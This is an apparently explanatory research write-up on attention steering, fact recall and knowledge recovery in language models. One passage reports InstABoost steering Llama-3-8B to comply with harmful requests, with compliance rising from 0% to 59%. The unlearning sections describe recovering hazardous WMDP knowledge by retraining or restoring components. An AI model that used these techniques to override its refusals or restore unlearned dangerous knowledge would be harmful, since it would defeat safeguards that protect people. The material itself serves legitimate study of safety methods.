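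The pronoun result needs some caution because the original measure rewards an empty answer, which has no pronouns left to change. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* and introduce a score that also requires the model to preserve the text. PASTA with its original head search lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 93 to 47, but another way of choosing heads raised it to 96.

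### A new fact beside the old one

The CounterFact task comes closest to changing what a model appears to know. The prompt has the same form as the Space Needle example, with an old fact, a new false one and then a question. The model succeeds if it gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle". PASTA raised the success rate to nearly 100% in both models, for both the original and reworded questions.

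This knowledge came from the prompt, which already contained "Paris", and not from steering. Reweighting can only change how much a head draws on each of the values available to it. Without the sentence about Paris, the steered model would have no source for that answer. A model edited with ROME would still answer "Paris", because ROME writes the new city into the model's weights.

PASTA clearly made the models rely more on the marked sentence, but it is less clear whether that sentence was competing with the models' memory or with the rest of the prompt. The prompt also contains "Seattle", so a model can give the old answer by copying it rather than recalling it. When Ortu and colleagues gave GPT-2 only a false statement, it repeated the false word 96% of the time without steering, whereas GPT-J preferred the new fact in only 42% of PASTA's unsteered prompts. The models and wordings differ,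 but the gap suggests that much of the competition came from the other sentence and not from memory.

PASTA may also weaken recall directly. It scales down attention to the words of the question, including the subject, and in some heads this could act like a partial attention knockout. However, "Space Needle" also appears in the marked sentence, so a head could still extract "Seattle" from there.

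The measure can't separate these effects. It compares only two probabilities, which may both be small, and a model can succeed without ever having learned the old fact. Li and colleagues take a high score to mean that the model has updated its belief, and they say the task requires factual recall. The score supports only the weaker conclusion that the model used the marked sentence. To test whether steering overrides memory, researchers would need to drop the "Previously" sentence and use only facts that the model can state unprompted.

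### Adding a bias in every head

Two later methods avoid the search for heads by steering all of them. They add a number B to the marked tokens' scores before the softmax, which has the same effect as multiplying their weights by M = eᴮ and then renormalising. PASTA fits the same description, with M = 1/α = 100 in the selected heads. If the marked passage starts with a share p of a head's attention, its new share is

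p′ = Mp / (Mp + 1 − p)

The methods set M differently. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) introduced SpotLight, which acts only when p is below a target share and sets M to the target divided by p. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) introduced InstABoost in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. It uses the same M everywhere, and they tried values of up to 20.

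| Method | M | New share if p = 5% | New share if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA, in selected heads | 100 | 84% | 9% |
| SpotLight, with a target of 20% | 0.2 / p | 17% | 17% |
| InstABoost, at its strongest | 20 | 51% | 2% |

SpotLight therefore makes its largest changes in heads that gave the passage almost no attention, whereas InstABoost barely changes those heads. Guardieiro and colleagues say this is why InstABoost doesn't need to select heads. They treat an instruction and the rest of the prompt as competing sets of rules, and prove that in this simplified model a larger B makes the instruction harder to override. But if B is too large, the language model loses details it needs for the answer.

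They compared the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, marking the instruction each time. These are the average success rates:

| Aim of the instruction | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express an emotion | 69% | 82% | 93% | 88% |
| Act as if seeking power or wealth | 86% | 89% | 79% | 93% |
| Comply with harmful requests | 0% | 0% | 3% | 59% |
| Avoid toxic text | 64% | 58% | 58% | 62% |
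| Answer factual questions | 63% | 56% | 58% | 63% |

InstABoost did best or nearly best on most of them, but no method improved on the plain instruction for toxicity or factual questions.

### Changing the keys

PASTA is slow because it has to edit the full table of attention weights. Fast attention software such as FlashAttention never stores that table. Li and colleagues' method, spectral editing key amplification (SEKA), avoids the problem by changing the marked tokens' keys before the model computes any scores. In its simplest form, the change is

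k′ = k + gPk

Here P is a matrix that keeps only the part of the key lying along certain directions, and g sets the strength. To find these directions, Li and colleagues paired short sentences with relevant and irrelevant questions. They recorded the keys of the answer words in each case and extracted the directions most associated with a relevant question. They steer only the heads whose keys differ most between the two cases. These heads are mainly in the middle and late layers.

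SEKA doesn't always increase attention to a marked token. Suppose a key is (1, 2), P keeps only its first number, and g is 1. The new key is then (2, 2). For a query of (2, 1), the dot product rises from 4 to 6, but for (−2, 1) it falls from 0 to −2. In Gemma-3-12B, the best setting for changing pronouns had a negative g, so the right sign can vary too.

The CounterFact results on newer models are the percentages of prompts for which the new fact was more probable than the old one. The last column gives the results when random directions replace the learned ones in the selected heads.

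| Model | No steering | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA | SEKA with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 57.7 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6 | 45.5 | 76.8 | 98.9 | 86.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.0 | 57.6 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 63.1 |

SEKA did best on all five models, but on three of them random directions came within four points of it. The learned directions made a much larger difference on Gemma-3-12B. As with model editing, a method's success is weak evidence that its chosen directions mean what researchers say they mean.

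SEKA is much faster than PASTA. On prompts averaging 4,362 tokens, Qwen3-8B took 0.55 seconds per sample without steering. SEKA added 0.03 seconds, and PASTA added 1.03. PASTA also needed 23 gigabytes more memory when the model processed ten prompts at once.

SEKA can also help a model find information in a long prompt. Li and colleagues gave models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models usually do worst when that passage is near the middle. Marking the middle passages considerably improved accuracy there, but marking all 30 could make the weakness slightly worse. Models steered with PASTA were generally less accurate than unsteered ones.

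Li and colleagues write that methods that add vectors to hidden states change what a model knows, whereas SEKA controls where it looks. This contrast is too sharp, because neither approach alters the weights, and a new attention pattern can also affect which stored facts the model retrieves. In these tests, though, the prompt is enough to explain SEKA's effect on the answers.

### Changing the values

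The V-Steer method, from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, scales the values at chosen positions and leaves the keys and the attention pattern unchanged. It is meant to make a model follow the system message, which the developer writes, when the user's message contradicts it. For example, the developer may ask for answers in English and the user for answers in French.

For each head, V-Steer calculates how much the two instructions contribute to the model's first predicted token. It steers the heads in which the user's instruction contributes more. By default it multiplies the values of the developer's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25. Multiplying a value by m has the same effect as multiplying its weight:

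Σₜ αₜ(mₜvₜ) = Σₜ (αₜmₜ)vₜ

The difference from ordinary reweighting is that V-Steer doesn't renormalise. Suppose a head gives the developer's instruction a weight of 0.2, the user's 0.5 and the rest of the prompt 0.3:

| Part of the prompt | Original weight | V-Steer | Same factors, renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's instruction | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.622 |
| User's instruction | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
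| Everything else | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.267 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.125 | 1.000 |

Renormalising takes weight away from the rest of the prompt, which may include the task itself. The paper's objections to steering attention weights are this side effect and the loss of speed. Reweighting made Llama-3.1-8B 2.4 times slower per token, while V-Steer changes the stored values once and then adds almost no delay. SEKA also avoids most of the slowdown, so the objection about speed applies to methods that edit the attention weights themselves.

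On a test of direct conflicts, V-Steer raised the share of answers that obeyed the developer from under 18% to between 70% and 92%, across three models from the Llama and Qwen families. Reweighting reached 58% to 79% and did worse than V-Steer in every setting. But the comparison doesn't show how well the complete PASTA method would have done, because it used PASTA's formula without its search for heads. V-Steer can also make a head's whole output larger, as the total of 1.125 suggests, and this may explain some of its advantage.

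The gains were smaller on IHEval, a broader test that includes conversation histories and tool outputs. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 11% to 38%, and Qwen2.5-32B from 43% to 64%. V-Steer barely helped when the conflicting instruction came from a tool.

### What strong steering costs

Most of these methods worsen a model's output when researchers apply them too strongly or too widely. With PASTA, GPT-J produced far more valid JSON but put the right occupation in it less often. Zhang and colleagues found that steering more heads made LLaMA-7B follow instructions more closely until the quality of its text began to fall, and they recommend 50 to 150 heads. V-Steer caused repetitive, broken output in 0.02% of cases with its selected heads and 0.29% with all heads.

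SpotLight's main problem is that it can make responses less relevant. Guardieiro and colleagues asked a model to define art while expressing sadness. With a target share of 0.2, it gave a sad definition of art, but with 0.4 it only described feeling sad. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reimplemented SpotLight and found that the recommended target of 0.3 significantly reduced performance, so it used 0.1 instead.

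Steering can also make a model overlook information in its prompt. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), researchers changed a model's queries to make it seek power, not to highlight any part of the prompt, and then gave it arithmetic problems. It often replied that information was missing, although the problem stated every number it needed. The researchers attribute this to attention moving away from the numbers. The failure resembles rerouting, except that the facts are in the prompt rather than stored in the model.

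Drawing more attention to the right words doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) put the words containing the answer in capitals or alternating case, without changing the model's internals. This drew attention to those words in every non-reasoning text model they tested, and the effect was weaker in reasoning models. Accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and alternating case in particular could reduce it.

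### When the prompt does not contain the answer

In most of these tests, the prompt contains either the answer or an instruction about how to respond. To find out whether steering affects stored knowledge, researchers need questions that the model can answer only from its weights.

Guardieiro and colleagues included one such test, using trivia questions from TriviaQA. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 52% correctly with no instruction, with the instruction "Answer the following question with the correct/factual answer", and with that instruction boosted by InstABoost. The score fell to 46% with PASTA and 43% with SpotLight, but each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so these drops may be due to chance. The test gives no sign that attention steering adds knowledge or improves access to it.

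This test is limited, however, because the researchers emphasised a general instruction to be correct, which gives the model little help in finding a fact. Emphasising the subject, such as "Space Needle", might strengthen fact lookup or attribute extraction. The main evaluations of PASTA, InstABoost, SEKA and V-Steer don't try this on questions whose answers are missing from the prompt, so its effect remains unknown.

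V-Steer's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, provide some indirect evidence. The options are in the prompt, but choosing between them often requires stored knowledge. The researchers used a simple version of V-Steer that strengthens the whole system message and weakens the whole user message, which contains the question. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 66.1% to 57.6%, or to 64.2% when they weakened the user message less. The stored facts were intact, so the model had probably become worse at reading the question, at using what it knew, or both.

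The results on harmful requests show that steering can also make a model produce content that isn't in the prompt. InstABoost emphasised an instruction to begin with "Sure," and answer even if the response might be harmful, and compliance rose from 0% to 59%. Any information in those answers must have come from the weights. The researchers measured whether the answers were harmful but not whether they were correct, so the result is better evidence that the model stopped refusing than that it recalled particular facts.

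*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison, but it studies inference-time steering in general, so its results may not carry over to attention steering. The researchers steered models to rely more on the text in their prompts. When that text contradicted a model's memory, the steered model followed the text more often. When the prompt contained only a question, accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the models could still use their stored facts. But when the prompt included distracting text, accuracy dropped significantly with every method.

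## Facts a model holds but fails to retrieve

A model can also fail to retrieve a stored fact when nobody has interfered with it. For example, it may complete a Wikipedia paragraph with the right name but answer a simple question about the same fact incorrectly. Such errors don't show which part of the model is responsible, so researchers have to intervene on its internal states to investigate.

### Stored but not recalled

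Calderon and colleagues measured how common these errors are, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, then asked it to continue the text or answer a question about the missing name. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four short questions, two forward and two reversed.

They sampled eight answers to each question, and a model passed if more than half of the gradable ones were right. Encoding required a pass on either of the two passage tests, while recall required a pass on all four questions. They tested recall in 13 models with and without thinking, which means generating intermediate text before the answer. These are the results for five of the models, as percentages of all facts:

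| Model | Encoded | Encoded, recalled directly | Encoded, recalled only with thinking | Encoded, not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without thinking and 11% to 12% with thinking. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model had encoded far more facts than the smallest, but it also had more encoded facts that it couldn't recall.

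Gemini 3 Pro had more trouble recalling rare facts than encoding them. It had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-read pages, compared with 84.6% of those from the most-read pages.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall exists because the recall test is much stricter. Many of the failures came from reversed questions. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but both reversed questions for only 74%. Since the passage tests also use the forward direction, the fairest estimate of GPT-5's retrieval failures is the 17% of encoded facts for which it failed at least one forward question, which is smaller than the headline figure but still substantial.

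When the models could choose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than forward ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. However, the options also let a model answer a reversed question using only the forward fact. Asked which tower stands in Seattle, it can recall the city of each tower on the list and pick the one that matches. The multiple-choice results therefore don't show that the model stores a separate link from Seattle to the Space Needle.

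Thinking helped mostly with facts the models had already encoded. In models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, compared with at most 20% of facts that had failed the encoding test. This suggests that thinking mainly improves access to stored facts, although some of the gain may come from inference or educated guesses. By contrast, prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step made them more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to give it consistently.

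### Recognising an answer the model never gives

Hidden states also provide evidence. Gekhman and colleagues asked three models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it was missing. They compared how well each model's output probabilities and a probe on its hidden states ranked right answers above wrong ones.

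The probe did better in all three models, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% in Llama 3 to 57% in Gemma 2. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The probe result is stronger evidence of stored knowledge than a correct multiple-choice answer, because the probe can detect information that the model fails to use in its output. But the probe reads hidden states from a prompt that already contains the proposed answer. Given an author's name, the model may retrieve facts stored under that name that it couldn't reach from the book's title. The result therefore shows that the model can recognise the link between title and author, but not that it could have recalled the author from the title and failed to.

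### Supplying the first token

A more demanding test gives the model only the beginning of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 16 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They inserted the first token of the right answer at the start of the response and let the model continue. Their main results exclude single-token answers, for which the cue would be the whole answer.

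The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of errors on English questions, depending on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected 46% of errors and made 5.5% of the correct answers wrong. The 70-billion-parameter version made a third fewer errors, but the cue corrected nearly the same share of them. Random tokens lowered accuracy in every model. The most likely wrong first token did too in the two larger Llama models, so starting the answer for the model isn't enough to improve accuracy.

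The cue can give information away. Given that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P", a model can guess "Paris" even if it has not stored the fact. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and tried each question with both its own first token and its partner's, so a question about Paris might also receive the "L" of London. They used questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely outputs, and compared cases in which the model had assigned the two tokens about equal probability.

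If a model knew nothing about the answer, it should continue the right start and the wrong one with equal confidence. Four models continued the right start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, clearly above the 50% expected by chance, so they had some stored information about these answers. But the preference is far from perfect, and many of the corrections may still be guesses that the cue made easier.

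A comparison with reasoning supports the same conclusion. Sok and colleagues let Llama 3.1 8B reason about each question 16 times without a cue. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. But the models could not reliably find the right start themselves, and they usually continued their own wrong start more confidently than the right one.

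This places many failures at the start of the model's answer but doesn't identify which component failed. The cause could be incomplete fact lookup at the subject, an attention head that draws on the wrong position, or a competing answer that outranks the correct one in the last layers.

### Exchanging keys and values

In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026), Dinh, Ding and colleagues intervened directly on attention. They started from a theory of human memory in which forgetting is often a failure to find a memory that still exists. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) develops this theory by separating the keys used to find a memory from the values that hold its content. It cites experiments in which people studied several lists of words and then recalled the second-to-last list. Their performance depended on the length of that list, not on how many words they had studied since.

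Dinh and colleagues propose that attention works the same way, with queries as cues, keys as an index and values as the store of content. They tested this on seven models by exchanging parts of the attention computation between two CounterFact prompts with the same number of tokens and different answers. If K′ and V′ come from the other prompt, the three versions are:

- keys exchanged: softmax(QK′ᵀ/√d) V
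- values exchanged: softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V′
- both exchanged: softmax(QK′ᵀ/√d) V′

Dinh and colleagues made the exchange only while the model processed the prompt and chose the first token of its answer. They then checked whether the first word matched the right answer to the original prompt or to the other prompt.

| Exchanged | What the heads mix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | The original prompt's values, in altered proportions | Right answer in about 30% to 40% of cases |
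| Values | The other prompt's values, in the original proportions | Other prompt's answer in 50% (OLMo 2) to 90% (Qwen2.5) of cases |
| Both | The other prompt's values, in altered proportions | Other prompt's answer in all cases |

They interpret the first result as forgetting, because the content is available but the model doesn't find it. They call the other two hallucination, because the model finds a match but retrieves the wrong content. These results fit the theory, but they also fit other accounts of where facts are stored.

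### Why exchanging both nearly replaces the prompt

The perfect score in the last row follows almost entirely from how a transformer works. Suppose the original prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", the other is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", both have the same number of tokens, and the exchange covers every layer.

Both prompts end with "of", so the hidden state at the last position starts out the same and produces the same query in the first layer. The keys and values now come from the Eiffel Tower prompt, so attention adds exactly what it would have added in that prompt. The MLP layer then receives the same input and produces the same output, which gives the second layer the same hidden state as well. This repeats up to the final layer, so the model has to answer the Eiffel Tower prompt even though "Space Needle" is still in its input.

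If the prompts end with different tokens, the original prompt still contributes its last token's vector. Everything else that reaches the last position comes from the other prompt, because other words can affect that position only through attention. The answer would therefore change regardless of whether the model stored its facts in MLP layers, attention heads or token vectors, so this result doesn't show which of them holds the facts.

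Dinh and colleagues did not exchange queries separately, because they consider this the same as exchanging both keys and values. The two exchanges give the same formula with the prompts' roles reversed, but each head's output is added to a hidden state from a different prompt in each case. The results could therefore differ, especially when the prompts end with different words.

### Are values the store of memory?

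The value exchange is more informative because the original prompt still determines the attention pattern, but it removes most of the original content as well. If the exchange covers every layer, the last position receives no value computed from "Space Needle". The building can then affect the answer only by changing the proportions in which the heads mix values from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

This also suggests why the exchange sometimes failed. Dinh and colleagues matched the prompts by length, but the subjects could still be in different positions. A head that gives most of its weight to the fourth token because "Needle" is there will miss the other prompt's subject if that subject is the sixth token. Exchanging the keys as well would correct this, which could explain the increase to 100%.

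Whether values store facts depends on how "Paris" gets into them. The head's value matrix is the same for both prompts, so only the computed values change places. It's reasonable to call values a content store if that means the content available to attention in a particular prompt, but it doesn't follow that the model keeps its facts there between prompts.

There are at least three ways in which the exchanged value could lead to "Paris":

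- Earlier MLP layers have already added "Paris" to the hidden state at "Tower", and the value carries it.
- The value carries only the identity of the Eiffel Tower, and later MLP layers look up the city.
- The head's own matrices turn the Eiffel Tower into "Paris", so attention does hold the fact.

All three predict that the model will answer "Paris" after the exchange. The first has good support in GPT models, where early MLP layers add most of the subject's attributes, but weaker support in Qwen. Choe and colleagues found that early attention contributed more than MLP layers to recall at the subject in Qwen-based models. The value exchange also worked best in Qwen2.5. Early attention may therefore have supplied some of the content in Qwen's values, but Dinh and colleagues' experiment can't confirm that.

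If exchanging values only in layers after fact lookup is complete still produced "Paris", the second explanation would become less likely. To distinguish the other two, researchers could take these late values from an Eiffel Tower run with the early MLP layers disabled at "Tower". If "Paris" still appeared, attention would probably be supplying the fact. If it disappeared, the values probably depended on the MLP layers, either to supply the city or to form a usable representation of the tower.

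The key exchange is better evidence about access, because the other prompt's keys can draw a head's attention away from "Needle". Dinh and colleagues also say that the content must still be available because the original values are intact, but that is only certain if they recorded those values in an undisturbed run. If the model recomputes them during the exchange, the wrong keys in early layers may prevent it from assembling the name "Space Needle" or looking up its city. Later values may then never contain "Seattle", even though the fact is still in the weights.

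It is also unclear whether misdirected attention causes the ordinary failures that Calderon and colleagues and Sok and colleagues measured, because both studies examined only the models' behaviour, not their attention patterns. Researchers could test this by recording the patterns when a model correctly completes a fact from its Wikipedia passage, then checking whether the same heads attend to different words when the model fails a short question about the same fact.

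### Zeroing the keys of keywords

In a second experiment, Dinh and colleagues tested whether distinctive words serve as cues for memorised text. They gave the models 512-token passages from books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and kept the passages for which the model could reproduce the next 40 tokens. They then zeroed the keys of up to 20 keywords per book in one to four attention heads. For *Alice*, their method selected words such as "dormouse", "caterpillar" and "whiskers".

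Zeroing the keys of keywords reduced verbatim recall more than zeroing the keys of random words did, except in the two Llama 2 models. The difference was greatest in OLMo 2, where zeroing keywords sharply reduced recall and zeroing random words had little effect. But the researchers changed every head in OLMo 2, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of the other models.

Dinh and colleagues describe a zeroed key as equivalent to preventing any word from attending to the keyword. It isn't, because a zero key produces a score of zero, and the softmax still gives that a positive weight. Suppose a keyword has a score of −2 and two other words have scores of −1. The keyword's weight is

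e⁻² / (e⁻² + 2e⁻¹) ≈ 0.16

Zeroing its key changes this to

1 / (1 + 2e⁻¹) ≈ 0.58

In this case, the intervention makes the head attend more to the keyword. It stops the head from distinguishing one keyword from another, but it doesn't necessarily hide the keywords as an attention knockout would.

The keywords may also matter simply because the model can copy them from the prompt. A continuation of *Alice* is likely to repeat names that have already appeared in the passage, so disturbing attention to "dormouse" could damage copying as well as recall. Random words are a poor control because they are less likely to be names that recur. Testing only passages whose continuations contain none of the keywords would remove the problem.

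Dinh and colleagues also found that, in each model, one dimension of one head's keys responded to keywords much more strongly than any other. They suggest that these units may store contextual memory. A strong response to "dormouse" shows that the unit helps represent or detect the word, but the text that follows the word in the book could be stored anywhere in the model.

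## Unlearned models: restoring old components and retraining on part of the facts

Unlearning trains a language model to stop recalling certain facts, usually because they are private, copyrighted or dangerous. It changes the weights permanently, so researchers can't bring an answer back by switching off an intervention, as they can after reversing an attention head. To find out whether unlearning erased a fact or only made it inaccessible, they have restored components of the original model or retrained the unlearned model on some of the facts it was trained to forget.

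### Why training a model to forget may not erase the fact

Most unlearning methods work on the model's output. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. On its own this soon ruins the model, so a common variant called gradient difference also trains on text that the model should keep:

loss = −(loss on the text to forget) + α × (loss on the text to keep)

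The number α sets the weight of the second part. Other methods train the model to prefer a different response, such as "I don't know". Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead pushes hidden states towards a random vector when the text concerns the unwanted topic.

None of these objectives requires the model to lose the fact. Suppose a late MLP layer contains a memory whose value adds 2 to the logit of "Seattle" for each unit of its coefficient. For the Space Needle prompt, the coefficient is 3, so the memory adds 6. Training could suppress this contribution by erasing the value or by lowering the coefficient to almost zero. Either change stops the model from answering "Seattle" and reduces the loss by the same amount.

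### Putting the original components back

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested which of these changes unlearning makes. They trained two models to unlearn ten well-known concepts each, including Harry Potter for LLaMA2-7B-chat and the Olympic Games for OLMo-7B. For each concept, they used 6,000 passages from the model's pretraining data or a replica of it. The training methods were gradient difference and direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response over another.

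They then restored three kinds of component separately, five neighbouring layers at a time. The MLP value vectors are trained weights, so they copied these from the original model. The MLP coefficients and the attention outputs depend on the prompt, so they recorded these while the original model ran and inserted them into the unlearned one. They measured the effect with a Knowledge Recovery Score:

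KRS = 1 − (error after restoration) / (error before restoration)

The error is the mean squared difference between the model's logits and those of the original model, averaged over the next 30 tokens for ten questions per concept. If restoration reduces the error from 5 to 1, the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means the model again responds exactly like the original.

Restoring a component in one layer also changes the input to later layers, so Hong and colleagues ran a stricter version of the experiment in which they held the other two kinds of component at their unlearned state.

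| Restored component | Score | Score with the other components held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP value vectors, any layers | Below 0.001 | Very small |
| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | Above 0.3 to 0.4 | At most about 0.08 (LLaMA) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| MLP coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and MLP coefficients | Above 0.9 | Not applicable |

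Most of the benefit of restoring attention came from its effect on later MLP coefficients. Unlearning had changed attention's output, but the new answers depended mainly on the coefficients in the last few layers.

The near-zero score for value vectors suggests that unlearning had hardly changed them, since replacing a vector with an almost identical one makes almost no difference. But Hong and colleagues inferred this from the scores and did not report a direct comparison of the vectors. The score could also be low because the coefficients were still suppressed. In the Seattle example, suppose unlearning has lowered the coefficient from 3 to 0.1. The table shows what the memory adds to the logit if its value is nearly intact, at 1.9, or completely erased, at 0:

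| Value after unlearning | Nothing restored | Original value restored | Original coefficient restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 5.70 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Restoring the value achieves little in both cases. Restoring the coefficient works only if the value has survived, so the high scores for coefficients are the better evidence that the value vectors were intact. But this evidence mainly concerns the last few layers, where recovery was strongest.

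Changing coefficients also changed answers to unrelated questions. When Hong and colleagues tested four unlearning methods, these answers drifted away from the original model's as training continued, along with answers about the target concept. This makes sense if many facts share the late memories that unlearning suppresses.

### When the restored state already contains the answer

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the MLP value vectors and changes how the model retrieves it. Their experiment gives good evidence about the vectors but weaker evidence about whole facts. By the last few layers, the original model has already retrieved the Space Needle's city and moved it to the end of the prompt, so the coefficients recorded there reflect the finished answer. A late value vector that favours "Seattle" can help produce that answer for many different facts,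 so it may survive even if earlier layers no longer link the Space Needle to Seattle.

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a transplanted hidden state can contribute by itself, using TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B was trained on all the authors, and another was trained without 5% of the data. The second copy correctly predicted 61% of the answer tokens about the missing authors, presumably because many of those tokens are easy to guess from context. Inserting a hidden state from the first copy into the second at the last position raised accuracy to 100%.

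The second model had never learned these facts, so the inserted state must have supplied the missing information. The model's remaining layers only had to turn that state into a word. The layer from which inserting the state worked reliably varied widely between prompts, so a method that always intervenes at one layer may act too late for some facts. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, a successful restoration in the last layers can't establish that the unlearned model still holds the fact, because the restored state may have supplied it.

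Transplanting states in the opposite direction avoids this problem. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, take hidden states from the unlearned model and insert them into the original. If the original model still gives the right answer, those states must contain nearly everything it needs. To rule out that the original model simply supplies the fact from elsewhere in its own computation, they repeat the test with states from a model that never learned the fact. For each layer they calculate

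erasure = (drop with the unlearned model's state) / (drop with the untaught model's state)

Here a drop means a decrease in the log-probability of the right answer. If the untaught model's state causes a drop of 2 and the unlearned model's state causes a drop of 0.5, erasure is 0.5/2, or 0.25. The full score limits each layer's ratio to between 0 and 1, then averages across layers, giving more weight to those where the untaught model's state causes a larger drop. A score of 0 means the information is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model retains no more of it than a model that never had it.

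They applied this score to 150 unlearned versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, made with eight methods, again using TOFU. One version, trained to answer "I don't know", averaged 0.08. It scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on every other type, including names and book titles. The model had learned a new response, but the old answers were almost unchanged inside it. Other methods changed more of the stored knowledge, and the best version made by training on plausible alternative answers scored 0.82.

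The measured erasure also depends on the method. For one answer, "historical fiction", converting the hidden states directly into words suggested an erasure of 0.80, while the transplant gave 0.21. Unlearning had apparently changed the states so that the direct conversion decoded them incorrectly, but the original model's later layers could still use them.

A low score is therefore strong evidence that a fact survives. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) finds that models with more measurable residual knowledge are more vulnerable to attacks that try to recover it. A high score is less conclusive evidence that the fact is gone because, like a failed probe, it describes hidden states and not weights.

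### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Retraining can reveal facts that don't reach the hidden states. When Deeb and Roger applied their relearning test to Llama 3 8B, they unlearned facts in the form of ordinary text. They then retrained the model on 628 of them as multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. Some of the questions asked for the years of historical events, and others came from WMDP, a collection about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. They measured

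recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

Retraining the original model as well controls for anything the training teaches about the question format. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method tested, provided that unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. Guessing contributes to this figure. If the original model scores 65% and guessing gives 25%, a model that knows nothing still has a recovery rate of 38%. But that is far below 88%, so most of the facts must have stayed in the weights.

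They found more resistance to retraining when the model had learned the facts in a separate training stage shortly before unlearning. Tests with invented people, including TOFU, use this kind of training, so they may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for pretrained knowledge.

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, repeated the relearning test with more methods. These are their results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which originally answered 65.6% of the WMDP questions and 63.2% of the questions about years correctly:

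| Method | WMDP: after unlearning | WMDP: after retraining | Years: after unlearning | Years: after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.2 | 66.8 | 25.9 | 50.6 |
| Gradient difference | 30.5 | 62.4 | 25.9 | 68.3 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 64.9 | 24.2 | 68.3 |
| Training on wrong answers | 26.2 | 52.2 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Negative preference optimization | 35.6 | 58.4 | 26.5 | 67.7 |
| Block re-insertion | 29.2 | 38.8 | 25.9 | 36.0 |

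After unlearning, most scores were close to chance. After retraining on other facts, many returned to their original level and some exceeded it, probably because the retraining also trained the model on the question format.

The paper's own method, block re-insertion, is based on the idea that ordinary unlearning changes a few "cover layers" that hide the knowledge in the rest. The researchers take a block of layers from an unlearned model, place it in the original model, freeze everything else and continue unlearning. The frozen layers can't learn to hide the answer, so the block has to change. They leave out the blocks containing the last two layers, partly because of Hong and colleagues' findings. Far fewer facts came back with this method, so the usual recovery is not inevitable.

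When retraining fails to recover facts, the model's general behaviour needs checking too, since a damaged model would also fail. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Retraining raised accuracy by 27 percentage points after unlearning with RMU and by 30 after unlearning with a variant of it. Some other versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had destroyed their general behaviour.

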